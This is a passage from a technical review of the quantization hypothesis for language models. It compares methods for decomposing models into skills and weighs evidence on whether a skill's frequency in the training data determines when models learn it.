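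A joint law also doesn't require discrete skills. The number n can vary continuously in all of these formulas, so they would fit just as well if n measured some smooth quantity. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a coupling between parameters and data from the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which predates the quantization hypothesis. On the full version of one set of runs, the combined formula had about half the error of Chinchilla's within the fitted range and about a third when extrapolating to larger models. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes how power laws can also arise when networks approximate a smooth function in ever finer pieces, so even a precise match between exponents would not show that the underlying units are discrete.

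## What units do other decomposition methods find?

A scaling law can predict a model's loss without identifying anything the model has learned. To find the units themselves, researchers have to look inside the network, as Michaud and colleagues did with QDG. At least four other approaches also divide a model's abilities into parts, but they differ on what a part is:

| Approach | What counts as a unit | Can several units act on one token? |
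|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility clustering | A group of tokens | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | A direction in the model's internal activity | Yes |
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the model's parameters | Yes |
| Recovery from checkpoints | A group of predictions that improve together in training | Yes |

Only the last approach was designed to find quanta. The others are still relevant because, if models consist of discrete skills, different decomposition methods should find similar skills.

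### Grouping tokens by their response to disturbances

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered 780,000 tokens from the Pile using the 14M Pythia model. They describe each token by its susceptibilities, one for each of 32 components of the model, such as attention heads. A susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. For a component C and a token y that follows the text x, it is

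χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on the token, L is the mean loss, and φ_C is the rise in the mean loss when only C's parameters change. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. It runs over many slightly altered copies of the trained network.

Suppose that altering one head harms the prediction of closing brackets far more than other predictions. The loss on a closing bracket then rises faster than the mean loss, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. On a token that doesn't depend on the head, the loss stays the same while the mean loss rises, so the susceptibility is positive. Two tokens with similar susceptibilities for all 32 components probably depend on the same parts of the model to similar degrees.

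To produce the altered copies, Gordon and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of training. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards their trained values. The estimates for the 14M model used 100 copies from each of four runs. When they used plain random noise instead, they found only 288 clusters rather than 510, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters.

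The clustering method links each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities and searches for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's links that lead out of it. If a group's members have 1,000 links of equal strength and 100 lead out of the group, its conductance is 0.1. The search starts at a random token and follows links at random, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often this walk visits them and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest, and the tokens above the cut form the cluster.

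Unlike QDG, this method doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of clusters, and it can leave tokens out. It discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that contain nearly everything the walk reached. The 510 clusters averaged 976 tokens each, so together they held about 64% of the tokens.

### What the 510 clusters contain

Most of the clusters concern grammar, punctuation, mathematical notation or code. Tokens with several uses provide the best evidence that the clusters reflect more than the token itself. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall into different clusters, as do opening brackets after a function name and opening brackets before a list item. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

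Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. To judge coherence, they checked whether 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters fitted a common theme. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted, and the researchers report only one cluster below 75%. They describe the evaluation in the main text as a random sample of 30 clusters, but the printed results cover twelve clusters picked for display, only some of them at random. The results are therefore weak evidence about the coherence of all 510 clusters.

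A cluster can also be coherent for a simple reason. In one of the twelve clusters, the token in 29 of the 30 examples is "be" in phrases such as "to be published", which a simple text search would find just as well.

The list also contains near-duplicates. Two clusters consist of "States" after "United", and at least three consist of "and" in lists. The clustering may have detected differences that the labels don't capture, but a reader would recognise fewer than 510 distinct skills.

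Larger models should have more quanta, yet the same procedure found 358 clusters in the 31M model and only 241 to 311 in each of the four models from 70M to 1.4B. Gordon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Larger models are harder to sample, distances between tokens become noisier with more components, and a model that responds to more patterns may have less distinct clusters. The 14M model's clusters also remained well separated when the researchers measured their conductance in the larger models. The falling count therefore probably reflects the method's limits rather than a loss of skills, but it also means the method can't test whether the number of quanta grows with model size.

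In the theory behind the method, a model responds to the underlying units by degrees. Gordon and colleagues call these units modes, which are patterns in the text that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to many modes, and the weights can take any value. A cluster forms where one mode dominates, much as QDG's clusters should form around monogenic tokens. Gordon and colleagues describe quanta as a very similar idea, but a model with graded responses could still produce clear clusters.

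### Features and feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues used to look inside QDG's clusters, can describe a token with several features instead of putting it in one group. The ones Gordon and colleagues used for comparison have 32,768 features for the 70M Pythia model, whose activity at one position is 512 numbers. Each feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, and the sum of the few active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, approximates the original activity.

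Gordon and colleagues counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Each cluster had about 98,000 candidate features across three layers, so some could match by chance, but most of the matching features were rarely active on other clusters, which suggests the agreement is probably not an accident. However, the features came from a larger model than the clusters did, and a single feature matched at least three of the clusters for "and". The two methods detect many of the same patterns but divide them differently.

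Researchers also choose the number of features. A small dictionary (the list of features) can reconstruct activity best by using its few features on common patterns, while a larger one has room for rarer patterns. This resembles the quantization hypothesis, with dictionary size in place of model size. However, the language model stays the same as the dictionary grows, so the order in which features appear depends on the autoencoder's limited capacity, not on what the model learned first.

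A larger dictionary can add rarer features, but it can also divide a feature into several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. For example, one feature for closing brackets might become separate features for brackets in code, citations and equations. Dictionaries of different sizes can each describe the model's activity reasonably well, so there is no single complete list of features to count.

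### Line breaks and a continuous quantity

One of QDG's clusters contained line breaks in text with a fixed line width, and susceptibility clustering found a similar group in legal documents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts such breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

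The task requires counting characters, although the model's input is tokens and doesn't include line lengths. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so a line break should come first. The word "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46. The model has to track the current length, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the number of characters left with the length of the predicted next word.

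Gurnee and colleagues first used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to look for features, with a dictionary of 10 million. Ten of these features tracked the number of characters on the line. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped and grew wider at higher counts, and usually two or three of the ten features were active at once.

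These ten features mark points on a continuous curve rather than forming ten discrete units. When the researchers averaged the model's activity separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along this curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The features' relative strengths indicate positions between the marked points, so the model's estimate isn't limited to ten values. Similar features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, but some split according to the width of the text.

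Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions changed the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activity for one count with the average for another changed whether the model predicted a line break before "aluminum".

The model represents the line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a width slightly above it. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Each head is most sensitive to a different amount of remaining space, and together they estimate it precisely. Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

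The skill that QDG isolated is therefore far from an indivisible module, at least in this model. It has several stages, many heads share the counting, and its central quantity is continuous. The small Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues studied may do the task differently, so the original cluster may not have had the same parts.

A continuous representation doesn't rule out sudden learning either. A model could learn the curve first, then abruptly start predicting line breaks once it can compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues studied only the finished model, but their mechanism suggests a way for the skill to improve gradually. When they trained a simple classifier to read the count from the model's early layers, its typical error was 5 characters. A model with a more precise count could place more line breaks correctly without learning a new skill.

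*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in another model and a small change of this kind. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation in the character-count representation before extra training on line breaks and 73% afterwards. These percentages measure the curve's shape, not its precision, but they show that such a representation can change by degrees.

### Dividing the parameters

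Parameter decomposition divides up a network's parameters, whereas features describe the activity those parameters produce. Its units are therefore closer than features to the original definition of a quantum as a computational module. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed two versions in 2025, and early applications were mostly to toy models.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the second version to transformers. In a toy model trained on induction, the method recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, it found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". The toy model is the more useful test because the researchers knew what the method should find.

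Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, called VPD, to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They write each of the network's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

A piece measures how far the layer's input points along its direction v and adds that amount of u to the output, so it contributes nothing when the input is perpendicular to v. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms that share the same space.

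The researchers train the pieces to add up to the original parameters and to reproduce the model's output using as few pieces as possible on any one input. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. The 2025 version tested random removals, which could easily miss a combination that breaks the model. VPD's test is stricter because it searches for the most damaging removals.

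In principle, these requirements also prevent feature splitting. Suppose one mechanism closes brackets in both code and equations. Splitting it into two full-strength copies, one for code and one for equations, would make the pieces add up to twice the original. If the copies were half-strength, every bracket would need both, so splitting would have no benefit. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders, another type of feature dictionary.

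The pieces often spanned several attention heads, which helps with counting modules when many heads share one job, as in induction. VPD found this shared structure in how the model attends to the previous token, the first step of induction. Another combination of pieces detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and rewrote by hand the parameters involved in predicting emotions. An edit with a predictable effect is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests what the piece does.

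Parameter decomposition suits polygenic tokens because it assumes that several pieces act together. However, the pieces are not discrete in the sense the hypothesis requires, because their contribution grows continuously with the input and a piece can be partly necessary. They may also be smaller than skills. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces into larger components but seldom used it because the pieces were usually interpretable alone. If closing a bracket takes several pieces, the method doesn't determine whether each piece is a quantum or the whole group is one.

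The pieces, like the clusters and features, come from a finished model, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned them suddenly during training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### Recovering quanta from checkpoints

Minniti and colleagues studied the training process to see whether units appear suddenly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, they trained a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters to turn digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". It learned from only 300 numbers, each with one to six digits.

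For every predicted word, they estimated how much each stretch of training lowered the loss through each layer. The estimate multiplies the learning rate by the overlap between two gradients, one for that prediction and one for the whole training set. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on average also improves that prediction. The result for each layer is a table of numbers P(e, t), with a row for every prediction e and a column for every training interval t. They then approximated the table as

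P(e, t) ≈ Σ a_q(e) × ρ_q(t), summed over the candidate quanta q

a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e uses quantum q and 0 if it doesn't. ρ_q(t) describes when the quantum contributes to learning. For example, if predictions of "hundred" in many numbers all improve during the same interval, one candidate quantum could cover them. A prediction can belong to several candidates.

The researchers added one candidate at a time and stopped when the next would explain less than 3% of a layer's original variation. This gave 13 candidates. A cut-off of 1% gave 22, so the number again depends on a setting.

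Three of the 13 candidates did nearly all their learning in the first interval between saved checkpoints, and the others did so in separate bands between about training steps 250 and 1,500. The method did not force the learning curves to be step-shaped, so the separate bands are some evidence of staged learning. But the method did require each prediction to either use a quantum or not, and this reduced how much of the variation the candidates explained. On new numbers, they explained between 45% and 53% of the variation in each layer, compared with between 75% and 79% for an unrestricted method with the same number of components.

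Part of the gap arises because the candidates can only improve predictions. About a fifth of the total effect in the table was negative, meaning that a training step that helped overall made a particular prediction worse. The simplest form of the quantization hypothesis also can't account for these negative effects.

To test whether the 13 candidates described a working model, Minniti and colleagues built a second network around them and trained it to imitate the original at 200 checkpoints. The rebuilt network had 10,432 parameters, or 36% of the original number. On 300 new numbers, it chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time when both received the correct preceding words. It did much less well on complete names:

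| Measure | Original transformer | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| Next word correct, given the correct preceding words | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Whole name correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

Exact-match scoring alone would account for most of the larger gap in the second row. If errors were independent and every name had five predictions, the accuracies in the first row would give about 70% and 48% in the second. The rebuilt network therefore approximates single predictions fairly well but is a poor substitute for the original.

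Some of the candidates were also hard to interpret. The researchers looked for a short description of when each one was active, such as when the last two digits of a group still have to be named, and scored how well that description predicted the candidate's activity. Six of the 13 scored at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. No part of the rebuilt network clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original network made its largest errors on such numbers.

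In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta and trained another network to follow it. Using that network's internal signals as extra training targets raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy on whole names from 84.9% to 94.7%. This shows that a discrete description can help train a model, but not that a model trained without it would learn the same units.

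General text is far more complicated than this task. English needs only about 30 different words to name every number below one million, and the rules fit in a short program. The smallest Pythia model has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the transformer in the recovery experiment. Each training step also used all 300 examples, so every step included the rare skills, whereas many of a language model's training batches contain no examples of a given rare skill. Minniti and colleagues say that before researchers can apply the method to less structured tasks, they need to check whether the same units recur across training runs and whether changing a unit in the rebuilt network predicts what happens in the original.

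## Does frequency in the training data predict what is learned first?

The pieces that researchers find in a finished model don't come with dates, but the quantization hypothesis predicts when training should have added them. The number of training steps T that a model needs to learn a skill should be inversely proportional to the skill's use frequency p:

T ∝ 1/p

Michaud and colleagues tentatively use gradients to explain why more frequent skills would be learned first. Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of text. A skill that helps on half as many tokens contributes about half as much to that average, so the parameters it needs should change half as fast. A skill 100 times rarer than another should therefore take 100 times as long to learn. With the exponent of 0.81 that they measured on sparse parity, it would take about 42 times as long.

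### Correlation, slope and cause

On logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line with a slope of −1. Most tests on language models report how closely learning time correlates with frequency, which doesn't tell us the slope. All three slopes in this table could come with a perfect correlation:

| Slope | Delay if 10 times rarer | 100 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (predicted) | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
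| −0.81 (sparse parity) | 6.5 times | 42 times | 269 times |
| −0.25 (invented) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |

A slope of −0.25 would also raise Pythia's predicted scaling exponent for training steps from 0.077 to about 0.31, because models would learn rare skills much sooner. The measured exponents are already below the original prediction, so the higher one would fit them worse.

Researchers use correlations with frequency to support three claims. The weakest is that models end up better at common things than at rare ones. A stronger claim is that they learn common things sooner, and the strongest is that frequency is the cause, so adding examples of a rare skill would make a model learn it earlier. A finished model can be worse at rare facts because it learned them late, never learned them, or learned everything at the same time but some things less well. Common and rare things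 also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, common words tend to be shorter, and a well-known city appears in many facts besides the one being tested.

### Counting strings instead of uses

The hypothesis concerns how often a skill helps with prediction, but researchers can only count strings. An article about Paris might contain the city's name 40 times. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France may help the model predict a few of these, but it could copy most of them from earlier in the article, so the count overstates how often the fact is useful. The count can also be too low, because the same knowledge may help predict a French article about "la capitale" that an English search would miss. General procedures, such as continuing a number sequence, are even harder to count because no single string corresponds to them.

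If every skill had the same ratio of strings to uses, the mismatch would not change the slope. If the ratio varies at random, it weakens the correlation and flattens the slope. Suppose the true slope is −1, but half of the variation in the logarithm of the string counts is unrelated to use. A standard regression would then give a slope of about −0.5, and skills 100 times rarer would seem to take only 10 times as long to learn. A shallow slope is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but its defenders can also too easily blame the counts for any disappointing result.

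### Words

The closest correlations between frequency and order of learning are for single words. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four models with 37 million to 109 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They tracked 611 words from a list used to study children's vocabulary. At about 200 points during training, they measured each model's average loss on up to 512 occurrences of each word.

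A word counted as acquired when a smooth curve through these averages had fallen halfway from the loss of random guessing to the lowest loss the model reached on that word. The logarithm of a word's frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the logarithm of its acquisition time. Adding word length, sentence length, concreteness and word class raised this only to between 92% and 95%. The models learned words like "the" and "she" first and words like "giraffe" and "popsicle" last. Frequency explained only about 1% of the variation in when children began to say the same words.

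Part of this correlation comes from the definition of acquisition, so it supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. In one of the models, random guessing gave a loss of 14.9 bits on the word "for" and the lowest loss was 4.4, so the halfway point that defines acquisition was 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. Since "for" makes up roughly 1% of English text, a model that ignored the context and predicted every word at its overall frequency would be well past that point. On "lollipop", the same strategy gives a higher loss than random guessing, so the model can count as having acquired the word only after it has learned something about the contexts in which it appears.

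The measure therefore dates different events for common and rare words. Chang and Bergen found that all four models passed through an early stage in which their predictions approached plain word frequencies. In one version of the 2023 theory, a model is in this state before it learns the relevant quantum, so the measure can date acquisition too early.

The problem doesn't explain the whole effect. Chang and Bergen also tried cut-offs at every tenth of the way between the two losses, and common words were always learned first. The strictest cut-off for "for" would be about 5.5 bits, or a probability of 2.3%, which a model couldn't reach by predicting the word from its frequency alone. But Chang and Bergen report only the direction of the effect at these other cut-offs, not its strength.

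A word is also a poor stand-in for a quantum. Predicting "walk" may require grammar in one sentence and knowledge of dogs in another, and the average over 512 occurrences combines these different skills.

### Single tokens in context

A test on single occurrences avoids that averaging. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* applies the same halfway rule to one million tokens, each in its own context, in five runs of a GPT-2-sized model. It then asks how much of the variation each property of the text explains:

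| Property | Acquisition time | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Added by predictability from the previous four tokens | 0.1% | 32.5% |
| All six properties together | 78.1% | 61.2% |

Frequency predicts acquisition time much better than it predicts final loss, so evidence that it predicts one doesn't show that it predicts the other. The correlation between acquisition time and final loss was only 0.31. In Chang and Bergen's earlier study of words, the correlation between acquisition time and lowest loss was about 0.9, but it fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 after they removed the effect of frequency.

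The simplest reading of the 0.1% is that acquisition time, as defined by the halfway rule, mostly reflects when a model learns how common each token is, plus a little about its context. The word "time" is easy to predict after "once upon a" and hard to predict in many other places, and a model presumably needs different skills for each. Yet a token's overall frequency, which is the same in every context, explained nearly all of the variation that the study could explain.

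The rule also gives acquisition times to tokens that the model never learned. The study examined 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the preceding words and among the earliest "acquired". For 96% of them, the loss never fell more than 5% below that of random guessing. Their loss reached its minimum early, while the model was still learning token frequencies, so the curve passed its halfway point almost at once.

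None of the six properties measured how often a whole pattern, such as "once upon a time", occurs in the training text. Predictability is different from frequency, because a very rare phrase can have a completely predictable ending. A count of whole patterns would be closer to use frequency.

There is some indirect evidence that the models learned more common token patterns first. At around step 1,000, their losses most closely matched those of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Later, they most closely matched those of predictors based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. A longer sequence is never more common than the shorter ones it contains, so the hypothesis predicts this order. But longer patterns are also more complicated, which could produce the same order.

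### Facts

Facts are better candidates for quanta than words because each fact is a definite piece of knowledge. Researchers usually estimate a fact's frequency by counting how often its two parts, such as "France" and "Paris", appear in the same document or passage.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an openly published model trained mainly on English. After 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the share of facts the model recalled had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of their frequency. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but reached 0.95 by step 30,000.

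These correlations use the share of facts recalled at each frequency, so differences between facts of similar frequency largely average out. Whether the model recalled a single fact was harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The best threshold for English, 108 documents, classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate.

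Outside English, the model recalled many facts that were too rare by the threshold, including 209 in Arabic and 248 in Ukrainian. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to knowledge the model had learned from English text. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it failed to recall. If one quantum serves several languages, its use frequency is the total over all of them, so counting only its uses in Arabic leaves out most of the total.

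Some of the successes may be guesses. They were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where a model can often be right without having learned the particular fact.

The English results also pose a problem for the predicted timing. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a fact, the threshold should have been around 860 documents at step 50,000, compared with 108 at step 400,000, because the model had seen only one eighth as much text. The model should then have learned facts with counts between 108 and 860 during the rest of training, but its English recall was already close to 80% at step 50,000 and hardly improved afterwards. Perhaps few of the facts lay in that range, since most had high counts in English. Some remaining failures could also come from the wording of the questions, which more training on the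 facts wouldn't necessarily fix.

The relationship took much longer to appear in Pythia. Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions with how often the relevant terms occurred in the Pile. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation emerged after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. It was largely absent from smaller models. This is again evidence about accuracy at a given checkpoint, so a model that can't yet answer a kind of question at all will show no correlation, even if it has stored some of the facts.

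### A threshold number of examples

A better test of timing is whether a model needs the same number of examples no matter how long it takes to see them, as the 2023 derivation for data assumes. If it does, the slope is −1.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found something close to this in about two dozen relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they looked for one linear function that maps the model's internal representation of the subject (Miles Davis) to that of the answer ("trumpet"). They scored the function by editing the representation of a subject and checking how often the model then gave a different subject's answer, such as "guitar".

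They searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for the names involved and counted how often each subject-answer pair had appeared in the same training passage by each of eight checkpoints. Pair counts correlated at 0.82 with the score, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the answer alone. This supports the idea that counts closer to actual use predict better. Pair counts also correlated at 0.74 with the 7B model's accuracy.

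Once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times, OLMo-7B almost always had a good linear function for it, whether this happened early or late in training. For example, a relation whose pairs each appear once every 41 million tokens would reach this threshold by the first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens. A relation about 49 times rarer, whose pairs each appear once every 2 billion tokens, would reach it only at the last checkpoint, at 2 trillion.

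The threshold was about 4,000 for OLMo-1B, which conflicts with the assumption that models of every size need the same number of examples. Merullo and colleagues caution that they had only three models, too few to establish how size affects the threshold. The averages also cover whole relations, so they don't show when the model learned any particular fact.

A model can also recall facts accurately without reaching the threshold or having an accurate linear function. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear function for this relation scored 44%. The model must have learned these facts from far fewer than 1,000 examples, or found the answers some other way, perhaps from clues in the names.

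### A common and a rare construction

In grammar, we can test cases where the strings differ but the skill may be the same. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" stands for the missing object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaced "who", the sentence would need an object such as "her". The same kind of link between "who" and a missing object occurs in a rarer construction, as in "Who the dancer is listening to is…". Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tracked both constructions across six checkpoints of Pythia 1B.

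The study used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one sentence to another that differs in a key word, such as "who" instead of "that". Each part's score is how much this shifts the model's prediction, so a higher score means the part matters more. The scores for the common construction came close to their final level by step 4,000, while those for the rare one were still below theirs at step 10,000.

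The order fits the hypothesis, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. The common construction is about 15 times as frequent as the rare one, so if the model learned the common one in 4,000 steps, it should learn the rare one in about 60,000, or about 36,000 with the exponent from sparse parity. The only checkpoint after step 10,000 was the final one, at step 143,000. The frequency ratio is also approximate, because it comes from a small collection of English sentences with grammatical labels rather than from the Pile.

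The study's main result is that both constructions depended on the same few attention heads in the middle layers, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If those heads implement one quantum, its use frequency is the sum over all the constructions that need it, and the rare construction should improve at the same time as the common one. The rare construction improved later, which suggests that the model also had to learn something specific to it, such as recognising "who" as a link when it opens the sentence. Kumon and Yanaka report similar trends for the other constructions they tested, so the delay is less likely to be specific to this pair.

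### Experiments that set the frequencies

To show that frequency causes earlier learning, researchers have to change the frequency. Michaud and colleagues did this with sparse parity by setting how often each subtask appeared, and their networks learned the more frequent subtasks earlier. When Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to some arithmetic examples during training, their model also learned most of them earlier. The evidence is less clear for induction, because adding more repetition to the text had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form.

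Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained models on artificial texts about individuals, each with several properties to memorise. In some datasets, all individuals were equally common, while in others their frequencies followed a power law, with a few appearing very often and most appearing rarely.

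With power-law data, the loss first fell for facts of every frequency, as the models learned the form of the sentences. It then fell soonest for the most common facts and later for the rarer ones. Since the facts were otherwise of the same kind, this is much better evidence that frequency affects timing than any correlation in natural text. But the main results group the facts into only a few frequency classes and don't give a learning time for each, so they don't show whether the slope is −1.

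Model size also limited which facts were learned. Models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even with sufficient training, and this threshold was higher for smaller models. The formula T ∝ 1/p can therefore apply only to skills common enough for a model of a given size to learn.

When all individuals were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased, then dropped sharply and levelled off. The simple version of the hypothesis predicts that the loss should fall in a straight line, because if each fact takes the same amount of space, a model half the required size should store half the facts. On a logarithmic size axis, that line would also look flat at first and then steep. Pan and colleagues instead suggest that the smaller models learned no individual fully, and that larger ones then learned some of the properties of most individuals at about the same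 time. If so, the models spread their capacity over many facts rather than learning as many whole facts as would fit.

Their theory also describes gradual learning. It assumes that a model can give any amount of memory to each fact, and that the avoidable loss on a fact falls smoothly as its memory grows. With limited memory, the best strategy is to give the most to common facts and none to those below a cut-off frequency. Among the facts that receive memory, one that is ten times as common as another ends up with roughly one tenth of the avoidable loss per occurrence.

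If the frequencies fall as k^−(α+1), this theory gives a loss exponent of α for model size and a bound with exponent α/(α+1) for data, apart from logarithmic factors. Michaud and colleagues derived the same exponents from all-or-nothing quanta. Models can therefore favour common facts over rare ones, and follow the predicted scaling laws, without learning any single fact in one step.

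## What besides frequency decides the order of learning?

The facts Pan and colleagues used were all of the same kind, so little besides frequency could affect when a model learned each one. Most skills, however, differ in difficulty, and some build on others. For example, a model can hardly translate a word and print the result in capitals if it can do neither step alone. The simplest version of the quantization hypothesis leaves out both effects by assuming that quanta are independent and that each takes the same number of examples to learn.

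### A shared order across language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for an order of learning that different language models share. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them, although nobody arranges the training text in that order.

They tested models on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Another 38 tasks combine simple ones, so the researchers know which skills each task is meant to require. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both adding "-ing" and capitalizing. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

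The models came from four openly published families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints from each, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. In the main analysis, they counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. They compared models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

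Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size. Amber's training data emphasised natural language, while Crystal's emphasised code. All the models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changing letters to upper or lower case usually came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally many harder tasks.

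Part of this agreement comes from tasks that no model learned. Liu and colleagues tied every task that never emerged for last place. Of the 38 combinations, the 14 that involved reversing a string usually stayed at zero accuracy. If two models both failed 14 of 91 tasks and learned the other 77 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still average about 0.39. Shared failures raise the correlation but cannot explain a mean of 0.81.

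The choice of threshold matters more. When the researchers instead dated emergence to when a model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that this relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. This objection is fair, but as with induction heads, a model can start improving on two tasks at the same time but reach a fixed threshold much later on one of them. The order therefore partly reflects how easy the tasks are rather than when learning began.

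The shared order also doesn't show what causes it. Different collections of web text probably require copying, plurals and translation in similar proportions, so models that learned skills strictly by frequency would also learn them in a similar order.

### Parts before combinations

In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both. All three involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task asked for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined tasks used single words, so the simple task may not have been a true part of the combined one.

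The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. A model must get every step right to get a combined task right. If it is 85% accurate on each of two steps and the errors are independent, it is only 72% accurate on the combination. The parts would then pass the 80% threshold first even if learning one had no effect on learning the other. The checkpoints are also tens of billions of tokens apart, which produces many ties, and ties count in favour of the hypothesis.

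The researchers also asked whether a model's internal activity shows which tasks it learns together. For each task, they averaged the activity at the position just before the answer, over only the prompts the model answered correctly. The average is a function vector similar to those Yin and Steinhardt studied. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy at every checkpoint from the accuracy on other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

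Over 26 combined tasks, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. OLMo-2 7B's predicted curve was almost perfect for translating a French word into English in capital letters, with an R² of 0.99, but the R² was 0.51 for translating from English into French in capital letters.

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. In Pythia 410M, the mean R² was 0.68, but the predictions were off by 19.5 percentage points on average. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even a generic rising curve would correlate with many of them. The method also needs prompts the model can already answer, so it can reconstruct how an ability developed but not forecast one the model lacks.

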